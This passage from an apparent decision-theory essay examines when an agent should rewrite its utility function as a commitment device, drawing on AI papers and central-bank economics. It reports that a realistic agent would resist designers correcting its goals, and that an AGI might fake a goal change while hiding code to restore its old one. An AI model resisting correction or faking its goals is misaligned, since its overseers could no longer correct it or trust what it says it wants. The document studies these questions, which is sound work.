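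In one of the paper's examples, a chess program can exploit a bug in its text interface to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To add numbers, suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the program earns 0.6 per step by playing well. After the replacement, it would play carelessly from the next step on and earn 0.1 per step by its original function.

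| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Value of keeping | Value of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its future policy | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the replacement because it counts the perfect scores it will give itself afterwards, and it would do so even if it correctly predicted its later play. In the worst case, it ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy those scores. The ignorant agent doesn't realize that the replacement will affect how it plays, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that the replacement would make it win fewer games, so it leaves its utility function alone. It will also resist its designers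 if they discover that they gave it the wrong utility function and try to correct it.

A realistic agent evaluates a rewrite by its original utility function and correctly predicts what it will do afterwards. A hedonistic borrower would instead use the function she would have after the rewrite. She would readily get rid of her dislike of unpaid debts, because her new function would assign the unpaid $50 a value of zero. She would just as readily become someone who is content to be penniless. A lender who understood her would expect her to drop the dislike as soon as repaying became inconvenient, so the dislike would never have got her a loan.

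### When the world reacts to the change

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility are "modification-independent". Given what the agent has done and observed in the world, the probability of the next observation must not depend on whether the agent has changed itself. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption and find it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

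The assumption fails for Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker acts the same way at the roadside whether or not it has given itself a penalty for leaving without paying, but the penalty affects whether the driver stops. With a ride worth $1,000,000, a fare of $10,000 and a driver who judges correctly 99% of the time, the penalty raises the hitchhiker's expected gain, measured by its original utility function, from $10,000 to $980,100. A realistic agent therefore adopts the penalty. It reasons as the chess program did but reaches the opposite conclusion because the driver responds to the change.

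By the time the hitchhiker is in town, the driver has already decided whether to stop, and the hitchhiker can't affect that decision by modifying itself. If nobody else is watching, the assumption now holds, and the theorem applies with the modified utility function as the hitchhiker's present one. Paying costs the hitchhiker $10,000. Its modified function counts removing the penalty and keeping the money as a loss of $10,001, so it keeps the penalty and pays. The theorem is therefore not an argument against adopting a useful penalty, and it gives the hitchhiker no reason to remove one after the driver has decided.

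The hitchhiker in the desert needed a rewrite that was hard to reverse. That becomes a problem only later, if the penalty keeps causing losses when there are no more drivers to persuade.

The theorem is also limited to the histories that the agent actually reaches, so a later policy may be terrible in all the others. That is harmless as long as the environment doesn't respond to what the agent would have done in those other histories. But in counterfactual mugging, when the coin lands heads, the predictor withholds the $100 because of what the agent would have done on tails, a history it never reaches.

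Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give three conditions in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that they think cover most cases where an artificial general intelligence would want to change its utility function. The agent must expect the change to serve its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partially. They note that the agent would serve its old function even better if it could merely appear to change. It might adopt a new utility function to win people's trust and hide a program that restores the old one later.

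The modified agent would not want a hidden program to reverse the rewrite. Miller and colleagues expect it to search itself for one, since its earlier self could have planted the program and falsified its memories. The search uses resources, which makes the rewrite less valuable by the original utility function. Partners may also suspect a hidden program and trust the agent less, even if there isn't one.

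### Small errors that grow

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that they always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) drop this assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. For each of four imperfections, they calculate how much expected utility the agent could lose from step t onwards compared with the best it could do from there. In the table, γ is again 0.9, so the most an agent can lose is 10, except in the last row. ε is the size of the error and is 0.01.

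| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions up to ε worse than the best | the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Has a utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Gives the next observation probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 at every step |
| Discounts the future too heavily | depends on both discount factors | about 8.5 out of 20 at every step, if γ should be 0.95 |

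The last three bounds can be large, but they don't grow with time. An agent that always chooses the best action according to its slightly wrong beliefs won't change itself in a way that looks worse to it, so its errors stay as they are. The first bound grows exponentially, from about 0.1 at step 23 to 1 at step 45 and 10 at step 67, by which time the agent may be getting nothing at all. An agent with the same small error that can't modify itself never loses more than 0.01 of what is still attainable. When ε is zero, the first bound is also zero, which recovers the result for perfect agents.

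The growth comes from discounting. A total loss that begins at step 67 amounts to 10 at that step, but discounted to step 1 it is only 10 × 0.9^66, or slightly less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 can therefore accept, at step 1, a successor that acts perfectly for 66 steps and as badly as possible ever after. With γ at 0.99, the maximum loss is 100, and it could begin at step 918.

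The bound applies to an average over histories, so the agent might also accept a successor that behaves badly only in a rare case. A loss of 9 with probability 1 in 1,000 lowers expected utility by 0.009, which is within the permitted error even if the loss occurs almost immediately.

An agent that really cares so little about the distant future has lost almost nothing by its own standard. Tětek and colleagues are concerned with agents that discount for another reason, for example because long-term planning would take too much computation. Their results are for the worst case, so such an agent may deteriorate less. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any step, that nobody corrects it from outside, and that it discounts exponentially over an unlimited future. They also assume modification-independence, so their bounds leave out any benefit from a driver or lender who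 responds to the change.

An agent that rewrites its utility function because it can't compute the best policy is likely to have the first kind of imperfection. Suppose a borrower discounts by 10% a year and can misjudge the value of a new preference by up to $2,000. If the preference will lose her $100,000 in 40 years, that loss counts for only about $1,480 today, so she may not notice that the preference is bad. If she keeps her original utility function, she can decide again later. A year before the loss, it counts for $90,000, which is far larger than any error she could make. If she has rewritten her utility function, she may see the loss coming just as clearly and still prefer to bear it, so her early mistake can become permanent.

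Tětek and colleagues raise the possibility that it might help the agent to know how unreliable its choices are, but they point out that, in their model, the agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors.

### Approving of a successor

An agent doesn't have to entrench a preference if it already approves of how its later self will decide. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and his co-authors say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second, given the chance. This trust depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties trust their later selves to keep them.

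UDT1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that compares whole policies, passes this test if the world is fair, meaning that expected utility depends only on the agent's effective behaviour. Effective behaviour is what the agent does when each self-modification is replaced with an action that looks the same from outside, and the agent then acts as the modification would have made it act. Fairness allows a predictor to respond to what the agent would do even when a self-modification changes that behaviour, which modification-independence rules out. In a fair world, UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, for the same reason that an agent with the ex ante optimal policy doesn't need a rewrite. The result doesn't cover lenders who read the utility function itself.

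Demski finds this result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 chooses its whole policy in one calculation, which no powerful agent could carry out. Once UDT1.1 has chosen the policy, its later self has nothing left to decide. A more useful result would let an agent trust a successor whose choices it can't predict in detail.

UDT1.0 comes closer, because it chooses its response to each observation separately. It trusts its later self if two conditions hold. The world must be fair, and whenever another policy is at least as good as its own, UDT1.0 must also judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action. The second condition excludes cases like the coin problem, where an agent stuck on choosing $10 for both sides of the coin would like to force itself to choose $20.

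In a further theorem, UDT1.0 reasons about its own decision procedure without knowing which actions it will take. This theorem requires more assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response and can't force further modifications. The agent must know that it follows UDT1.0, and it must expect that learning one of its responses won't change which other response is best. It must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice would be. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, which an agent short of computing power can't do. Demski and his co-authors present all these results as preliminary sketches.

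They also observe that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent modification is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. A borrower can try a repayment plan for a year, but if she commits to a preference for life, she can infer little from a good first year about how the fortieth will go.

Another example suggests what kind of successor an agent should want. In a version of counterfactual mugging, the coin may have any bias, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. It should then pay $10 for the chance of $100 only if the probability of the side on which it has to pay is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Suppose every bias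 was equally likely beforehand and 29 of 30 practice tosses land on the paying side. The probability of that side is now about 94%, and paying in the first version loses an average of about $3 per game. An agent with an $11 penalty for refusing pays in both versions and does not want to become an agent that distinguishes between them.

### One change after another

After an updateful agent adds a penalty to its utility function, it approves of what its later self will do in the situations the penalty covers. In other situations it is as unreliable as before, so it may want to change itself again when it expects a new kind of predictor. It will judge the second change by the utility function that resulted from the first.

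Miller and colleagues give an example of how rewriting a utility function can turn out badly. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only thumbtacks. They form an alliance and, to make it binding, both change their utility functions to give half the weight to each item. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. The numbers below are illustrative.

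| Stage | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the first agent's original function | Score by its shared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alliance | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| War with the third agent | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Giving in to the third agent | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The agent that began by wanting paperclips joins the alliance because 120 is better than 100. It gives in when the third agent appears because 100 is better than 60. It agreed to both changes because each was an improvement by the utility function it had at the time, but it ends up in a world without paperclips, which it now hates.

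To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that the first change should include a strong dislike of any later change that would make things worse by the original function. Each later change would have to carry the same protection for all the functions before it. But an agent may have reason to limit this protection, which could also stop its future self from making changes the original function would favour. Omohundro doubts that an aversion to self-modification would be much of an obstacle. An agent that felt sick at the thought of altering its own code might build another agent to do what it couldn't, so a dislike of the results would be harder to evade than a dislike of the act.

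### Human preferences

All these arguments concern an agent with an exact utility function that stays the same until the agent decides to replace it. Human preferences are less precise and less stable. Everitt and colleagues remark that people could in principle modify their own brain circuitry, but for now can do so only crudely. A woman who works on herself until she dislikes defaulting can't set the dislike at exactly $10,001. It may turn out weaker or broader than she intended, and it may fade if she borrows nothing for twenty years. The argument for goal preservation doesn't rule out such fading, because it applies only to changes that an agent can foresee and prevent.

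Learning can also change what a preference applies to. Hibbard suggests that people build a model of the world and attach their motives to things in it, such as their mothers, and that these attachments may shift as the model improves. The borrower might still dislike unpaid debts but come to think that money demanded by a swindler was never a debt, and she would then stop paying him.

A person may also want to be rid of a preference while she still has it. If the woman with the $50 debt is troubled by the guilt she would feel, she has a good reason to see the hypnotist, who would spare her both the guilt and the detective's fee. If she cares about the man being repaid, the treatment would only make her stop caring, and he still wouldn't have his money. Most people who feel guilty about a debt probably have both motives, along with other aims that the guilt interferes with, so they can come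 to see the guilt as excessive and try to weaken it. They can therefore escape a bad commitment more easily than an agent that maximizes a single modified function, but a lender also has less reason to rely on their guilt.

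## How strong the change should be and when it should lapse

A lender would like a borrower's guilt to be strong and permanent, but the borrower does better with guilt that is just strong enough to get her the loans and ends when she stops borrowing. Economists have studied a similar choice in detail, because governments also make promises they will later want to break.

### A banker who dislikes inflation

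A government can raise output and employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But firms and workers anticipate this and agree on higher wages in advance, so the country gets inflation and no extra jobs. Promising low inflation doesn't help, since the government would want to break the promise once wages were set. As one remedy, Rogoff (1985) proposes in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

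We can treat society's preferences as the original utility function, the banker's as the modified one, and the people who set wages as the predictors. In a simple version of the model, output relative to its normal level is

y = π − πᵉ + ε

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages, and ε is a shock with mean zero and variance σ². The banker sees the shock before choosing π, but the wage-setters don't. Society's loss is

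π² + λ(y − k)²

Here λ is the weight society puts on output, and k, which earlier stood for a penalty, is how far above normal society would like output to be. The banker multiplies the π² term by 1 + δ. This leads to the same choices as minimizing π² + w(y − k)², where w = λ/(1 + δ). A banker with w = λ shares society's preferences, and one with w = 0 cares only about inflation.

Given πᵉ and ε, the banker does best with

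π = w(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + w)

The wage-setters know this and expect the average, which gives πᵉ = wk. Substituting this back, inflation is wk − wε/(1 + w) and output is ε/(1 + w). Society's expected loss is therefore

w²k² + σ²(w² + λ)/(1 + w)² + λk²

The first term is the loss from average inflation, the second is the loss from shocks, and the third is a fixed loss, because output never averages more than its normal level. The table uses λ = k = 1 and σ² = 4.

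| Banker | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Fixed loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's preferences (w = 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Best choice (w ≈ 0.53) | 0.28 | 2.19 | 1 | 3.47 |
| Cares only about inflation (w = 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Ideal commitment | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Under ideal commitment, the government binds itself to keep inflation at zero on average while responding to shocks as society would choose. If a shock cuts output by 2, for example, the government raises inflation by 1, which halves the fall in output. A banker who cares only about inflation does nothing, and output falls by the full 2.

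A moderate change is best. As with the slightly overconfident firm, the first small step away from society's preferences does almost no harm, and it lowers average inflation at once. Near the other extreme, average inflation is so low that letting it rise a little does almost no harm, and the response to shocks improves noticeably. Rogoff uses a similar argument to show that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. In the example, the ideal banker weighs inflation about 1.9 times as heavily as society does. A banker who weighs it more than about 5.6 times as heavily leaves society worse off than one who shares its preferences.

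An agent should change its preferences less when it expects larger shocks (a higher σ²). If σ² were 1, the ideal banker would weigh inflation about 3.2 times as heavily as society does, and even a banker who cared only about inflation would be better than no change. But if society chose the ideal banker for σ² = 1 and σ² turned out to be 16, its loss would be about 11.3, compared with 10 if it had left preferences alone.

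Which part of the loss function changes also matters. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1995) finds that a banker with a lower inflation target is better than one with a heavier weight on inflation. In the example, the banker keeps society's weights but aims for inflation of −1. The temptation to raise output adds 1, so inflation averages zero, and he still responds to shocks as society would like. The loss is 3, the same as under ideal commitment. This result assumes that unemployment in one period doesn't carry over into the next.

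The lower target has the same effect as adding a penalty of 2 per unit of inflation to the banker's loss, since (π + 1)² is π² + 2π + 1. This penalty resembles the hitchhiker's penalty for leaving without paying, which offsets one temptation and otherwise leaves the agent's preferences as they were. A heavier weight on inflation can still be useful if the temptation varies. Herrendorf and Lockwood show this in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, for a model in which wage-setters learn something about the shock in advance and the government can't adjust the banker's instructions to every circumstance.

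The analogy with utility rewriting fails for shocks the agent hasn't imagined. Society doesn't know what ε will be, but it knows the distribution, so it can calculate the best w. An agent that has never thought of impostors can't include them in such a calculation. Society can also dismiss its banker, whereas an agent that has changed its own preferences may not want to change them back.

Even central banks meet circumstances that the simple model leaves out. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, returned to the theory of central bankers' contracts because interest rates had reached their lower limit and central banks had resorted to buying assets on a large scale. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, calls this kind of ignorance deep uncertainty and recommends designing institutions on the assumption that one's model of the economy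 may be wrong. An agent can do something similar by limiting the change it makes to its utility function.

### A narrow scope

The simplest limit is to narrow the situations the new preference covers. Suppose the agent that expects twenty games of counterfactual mugging restricts its penalty to predictors who can show a record of past payments. If only fifteen of the twenty can, it gains $675 instead of $900, but it no longer pays an impostor who demands $5,000. The restriction is worth the lost $225 if the probability of meeting such an impostor is above 4.5%. The agent may not know that probability, but it can still limit the preference to the kinds of case it has examined.

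A preference is attractive because it would apply to lenders and drivers the agent had not yet imagined. Narrowing its scope gives up part of that advantage, and if the scope is narrow enough, a contract would work about as well.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) shows where to set a limit when an agent wants to resist temptation but also needs room to respond to events. A woman plans how to divide her income between immediate spending, c, and saving, s. When she plans, she values the outcome at θU(c) + W(s), where θ is how badly she will need money immediately. When she chooses, she values it at θU(c) + βW(s), with β below 1, so she is tempted to spend too much. She learns θ only when she chooses, and nobody else can observe it. In advance, she can rule out some of her options but can't insure herself.

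They find that the best restriction includes a minimum level of saving, and that for many distributions of θ she needs no other restriction. The table shows the minimum when U and W are logarithms and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

| β | Minimum saving, share of income | How often it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50% | always |

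As temptation grows, the minimum rises and leaves her less freedom. With β = 0.8, it binds whenever her need is above 1. Her need averages 1.25 in those cases, and she would have planned to save 44% at that level of need.

She could get the same result by acquiring a strong dislike of saving less than 44% and keeping her other preferences the same. The limit belongs at the high end of spending because that is where she can be most certain that she is being tempted. If her need were 1.3, she would spend as though it were 1.3/0.8, or about 1.63, which is higher than her need could ever be.

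The conclusion changes if her need has no upper limit. Suppose θ follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α, in which very large values are rare but possible. With β = 0.8 and a need of t, she spends as though her need were 1.25t. Her need averages αt/(α − 1) across the cases where it is at least t. If α is 3, that average is 1.5t, so any minimum would hold her spending too low on average in the cases where it applied, and she should impose none. If α is 6, the average is only 1.2t, and she should give up all freedom of choice. The dividing line is α = 5, and she would need data on very rare emergencies to know which side of it she is on.

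*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrects two of the original paper's results and shows that the best restriction sometimes makes people throw money away, even in the state where they need it most. An agent might therefore allow itself an exception but penalize itself for using it.

### An expiry date

An agent can also limit how long the new preference lasts, but the end date has to be part of the preference itself. Suppose a woman acquires a dislike of defaulting on any debt and books a hypnotist to remove it in five years. When the five years are up, she will want to cancel the appointment, because agents generally protect their goals. If she instead acquires a dislike of defaulting on debts she takes on during the next five years, she has no reason to prolong it, because it never covered later debts.

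The expiry date should apply to when she borrows, not when she repays. If her guilt about every debt ended on the same day, she would have no reason to repay anything due after that day, and lenders who understood this would refuse to lend to her long before then.

When the preference lapses, she has her original utility function again and can use it to judge whether to renew the preference. Suppose the dislike gains her $300 a year while lenders respond to it and costs her $500 a year after they stop. Each year, lenders have a 10% chance of stopping for good. A review takes $200 worth of her time and always gives the right answer. Her expected gain over twenty years depends on how often she reviews the preference.

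| The preference lapses unless renewed | Expected gain over 20 years |
|---|---|
| every year | $203 |
| every 2 years | $807 |
| every 5 years | $574 |
| every 10 years | −$619 |
| never | −$3,675 |

Frequent reviews use up most of the gain, but a preference that never lapses is much worse. Even if she doesn't know that the chance is 10%, a two-year limit keeps her from losing more than $1,000 before she reviews the preference.

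A preference with an expiry date is useless to anyone who needs a promise about the distant future, unless existing commitments remain binding after that date. Others can also wait for the preference to lapse. For example, a blackmailer who knows that an agent's dislike of giving in ends in March can delay his demand until April.

Lohmann suggests a different kind of ending, which she names after the *Sollbruchstelle*, the German engineering term for a machine part that is designed to break under stress, protecting the rest of the machine, and to be easy to repair. She contrasts the gold standard, whose collapse did great economic harm, with the German central bank, which went through major reforms in 1957 and 1992 without disrupting the economy. This gives an agent a reason to add a separate term to its utility function. It can drop a dislike of unpaid debts without changing anything else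 it cares about, but a new idea of what money is for would be harder to drop.

### A capped penalty

An updateful agent with a penalty of k for breaking a commitment will still break it if it expects to gain more than k by doing so. So whenever the penalty changes its choice, the agent gives up at most k of expected utility, measured by its original utility function and its beliefs at the time. If it has several commitments at once, it can lose up to k on each.

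This limit holds even in circumstances that nobody foresaw. The agent with a penalty of $10,001 lost $5,000 to the impostor, and Alice, with a penalty of 9.5 for swerving, lost 9 by crashing. Neither loss could have exceeded the penalty unless the agent was also mistaken about its situation. The harm from the change in Rogoff's banker has no such limit, because the change multiplies part of the loss function, so the harm grows roughly with the square of the shock.

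The penalty should therefore be only a little larger than the temptation it must overcome. The woman who hired a detective for $3,000 had a penalty of $10,001 on a debt of $50. If she had instead set the penalty at 1.2 times the debt, up to a maximum of $12,000, she would have been willing to spend no more than $60 in all to repay her acquaintance, and she would soon have stopped looking for him.

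But she would also default on any debt much larger than $12,000, and lenders who can predict this won't lend her that much. She may also want to limit the total penalty as well as the penalty on each debt, because if she owes $10,000 to each of five people and suddenly needs an operation, her penalties for not repaying them add up to $60,000.

Governments face this tradeoff when they promise to keep a fixed exchange rate. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) observe that a stronger commitment raises the penalty for deviating, and that this penalty is a key reason policymakers hesitate to make one.

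### An override at a price

Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) studies a way to combine a strong commitment with some freedom. Society appoints a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but the government can overrule or dismiss him if it accepts some harm to itself, such as a political scandal. As Lohmann later summarized the result, in extreme circumstances the banker gives way just enough to make the government indifferent between accepting his policy and overruling him. The government therefore never actually has to suffer that harm.

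We can add an override to the earlier example. Suppose the shock is 0 with probability 3/4, +4 with probability 1/8, and −4 with probability 1/8, so its variance is still 4. The banker cares only about inflation.

| Price of overruling the banker | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.46 | 3.28 |
| 1 | 3.39 |
| 4 | 4.14 |
| too high for the government ever to pay | 5.00 |

If the penalty for overruling the banker is 1, he allows no inflation in ordinary times. When a shock cuts output by 4, he raises inflation to 1.86, less than the 2.57 the government would prefer. The total loss is 3.39, compared with 3.47 under the best banker who cannot be overruled, even though the banker who can be overruled has the most extreme preferences possible. With no penalty, society is only as well off as if it had not appointed him, and with a penalty of 4 it is worse off.

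A capped penalty already lets an agent break its commitment when the gain exceeds the penalty, but that penalty exists only in its modified utility function. An override restores the original function for one decision, so using it must cost the agent something it values under that original function. If the hitchhiker could override its dislike of leaving without paying, it would do so on reaching town, because that would save it $10,000. It could prevent this by depositing $12,000 with a friend and agreeing to forfeit the money if it used the override. It would then keep its word unless breaking it was worth more than $12,000.

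The drawback is that an agent in a real emergency also loses its deposit, whereas an agent that overcomes a capped penalty loses nothing as measured by its original utility function. The capped penalty is therefore better for an agent that can set it exactly. A person whose guilt has turned out stronger than she intended may need the override but not want to use it, so she should give a friend who knows her original reasons the power to use it for her.

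Savings accounts that charge for early withdrawal are similar. In a 2012 working paper, Ambrus and Egorov note that many people withdraw early despite the charge, often because they urgently need cash. They show that the best available commitment can include one, even though the charge wastes money.

Sometimes other people can allow an exception without penalizing it. Lohmann argues that governments keep their commitments because an audience, such as voters or financial markets, would punish a breach, and that a well-informed audience will excuse a breach it considers justified. The German central bank announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Each time, it explained why to the specialists who followed the bank, and its reputation didn't suffer. Voters can punish much more severely but can't follow such explanations, so they may punish breaches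 whether or not they are justified.

A borrower could change her utility function so that she dislikes only defaults her lender hasn't agreed to. If she needs the money for an operation, she can ask him for more time. He knows the loan and can judge her reasons, and she doesn't have to work out an exception in advance. But he may refuse for selfish reasons, and a blackmailer or an impostor would never release her.

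### Emergencies on purpose

Any exception gives others a reason to create the circumstances in which it applies. Suppose an agent has a strong dislike of giving in to blackmail, but can override it by forfeiting $10,000. A blackmailer who wants $1,000 gets nothing by threatening to do $5,000 of damage, because giving in would cost the agent $11,000. So he looks for a way to do $15,000 of damage, and the agent pays. If the agent had no override and disliked giving in strongly enough, the blackmailer would have foreseen its refusal and left it alone, so the override loses the agent $11,000.

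A capped penalty has the same weakness. With the earlier penalty of $4,500, any threat of more than $5,500 will get the blackmailer his $1,000. A predictor can also exploit an open-minded agent by showing it something new just to make it revise its plan.

The agent can reduce the danger by never using an override to benefit anyone whose demand created the emergency. The hitchhiker might let itself keep the fare to buy medicine, but never to pay a blackmailer. This works only if the agent can tell who caused an emergency.

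The agent may also bring about an extreme case itself. A borrower who is allowed to default when she has no money can spend it all the week before repayment is due. The advice for extreme cases therefore depends on who can confirm that a case is extreme. In the example with the banker, the government also sees the shock, and the banker gives way when it is extreme. In Amador and colleagues' model, only the saver knows her need, and the best plan allows her no discretion when it is extreme.

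Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* studies what happens when someone can check the facts at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent can act freely below the threshold, and if the threshold constrains it enough, it can ask for a check and then take whatever action the facts justify. If the cost is higher, it may be best to require a check only for actions in the middle of the range.

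### Exceptions that take too long to apply

Some checks require computation, which reduces the time a new preference saves. The trader who spent 30 hours finding and checking a new preference saved five minutes on each deal, so she broke even after 360 deals. If she adds an exception that takes four minutes to check on every deal, she saves one minute per deal and breaks even after 1,800 deals. If the check takes five minutes or more, she never breaks even.

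She can avoid most of this work with a quick test for whether she needs the full check. If she considers the exception only for deals above $10,000, and one deal in twenty is that large, she spends an average of 12 seconds per deal on it and breaks even after 375 deals. But a swindler who learns of the test can keep his demands at $9,900.

The most accurate exception would apply whenever the new preference conflicts with the ex ante optimal policy, but checking for that would take all the computation that the new preference was meant to avoid. The agent also can't list all the exceptions in advance. Halac and Yared similarly note in their work on government budgets that a constitution can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock.

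Exceptions can also make the agent harder to predict. A driver may be able to tell from a hitchhiker's face that it hates leaving without paying, but she probably can't tell which six conditions limit that aversion. *Optimal Inflation Targets, "Conservative" Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts: Comment*, a published reply to Svensson, argues that varying instructions with circumstances may undermine their credibility, and that fixed instructions can do equally well in his model.

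### Judging a proposed change

Suppose a woman expects to borrow $2,000 eight times over the next five years, and each loan is worth $400 to her. She could judge a new dislike of defaulting in the following order.

1. She asks who will treat her differently and whether they can detect the change. If nobody can, or if she could sign a contract with each lender, she leaves her preferences alone.
2. She estimates the largest temptation she expects to face, which is $2,000, and sets the penalty a little higher, say at $2,400.
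3. She compares the gain with the possible loss by her original utility function. The loans are worth $3,200 in total. If repaying turns out to be a mistake once in the eight loans, the penalty can lose her at most $2,400. Finding and checking the preference takes 30 hours, which she values at $600. She still comes out $200 ahead.
4. She looks for situations where her old and new preferences conflict most, such as a lender who has died or a demand from someone she doesn't know, and narrows the scope to exclude them.
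5. She makes the end date part of the preference, so that it covers only loans she takes out in the next two years, and plans to review it then.
6. She decides whether to allow an override. If she does, she settles who can confirm an emergency and makes sure that nobody can profit from causing one.
7. She counts the time again with all these conditions included. If applying them takes longer than thinking each case through, she removes some of them or drops the idea.
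8. She writes down her reasons and estimates and gives them to a friend, because after the change she may judge it differently.

The change is most clearly failing if lenders would treat her the same without it, which means her readiness to repay no longer has the influence that Diffractor's measures are meant to capture. A change in who approaches her is also a warning. Strangers may start asking her for money, and their demands may fall just below the penalty or just inside the conditions for an override.

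Her behaviour can show that the penalty is badly set. If she spends large sums to keep small promises, or turns down good loans for fear of defaulting by accident, the penalty is probably too high. If she spends her evenings working out whether a debt counts, the change no longer saves her computation. How often she uses the override is harder to interpret. Frequent use suggests that the penalty for using it is too low or the scope too wide, but a lack of use need not indicate a problem, since in Lohmann's model the government never uses its override and the arrangement works well.

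She may also start putting off her reviews or asking her friend to give back the written reasons. By then she may not see any of this as a problem, so her friend should watch for these signs.
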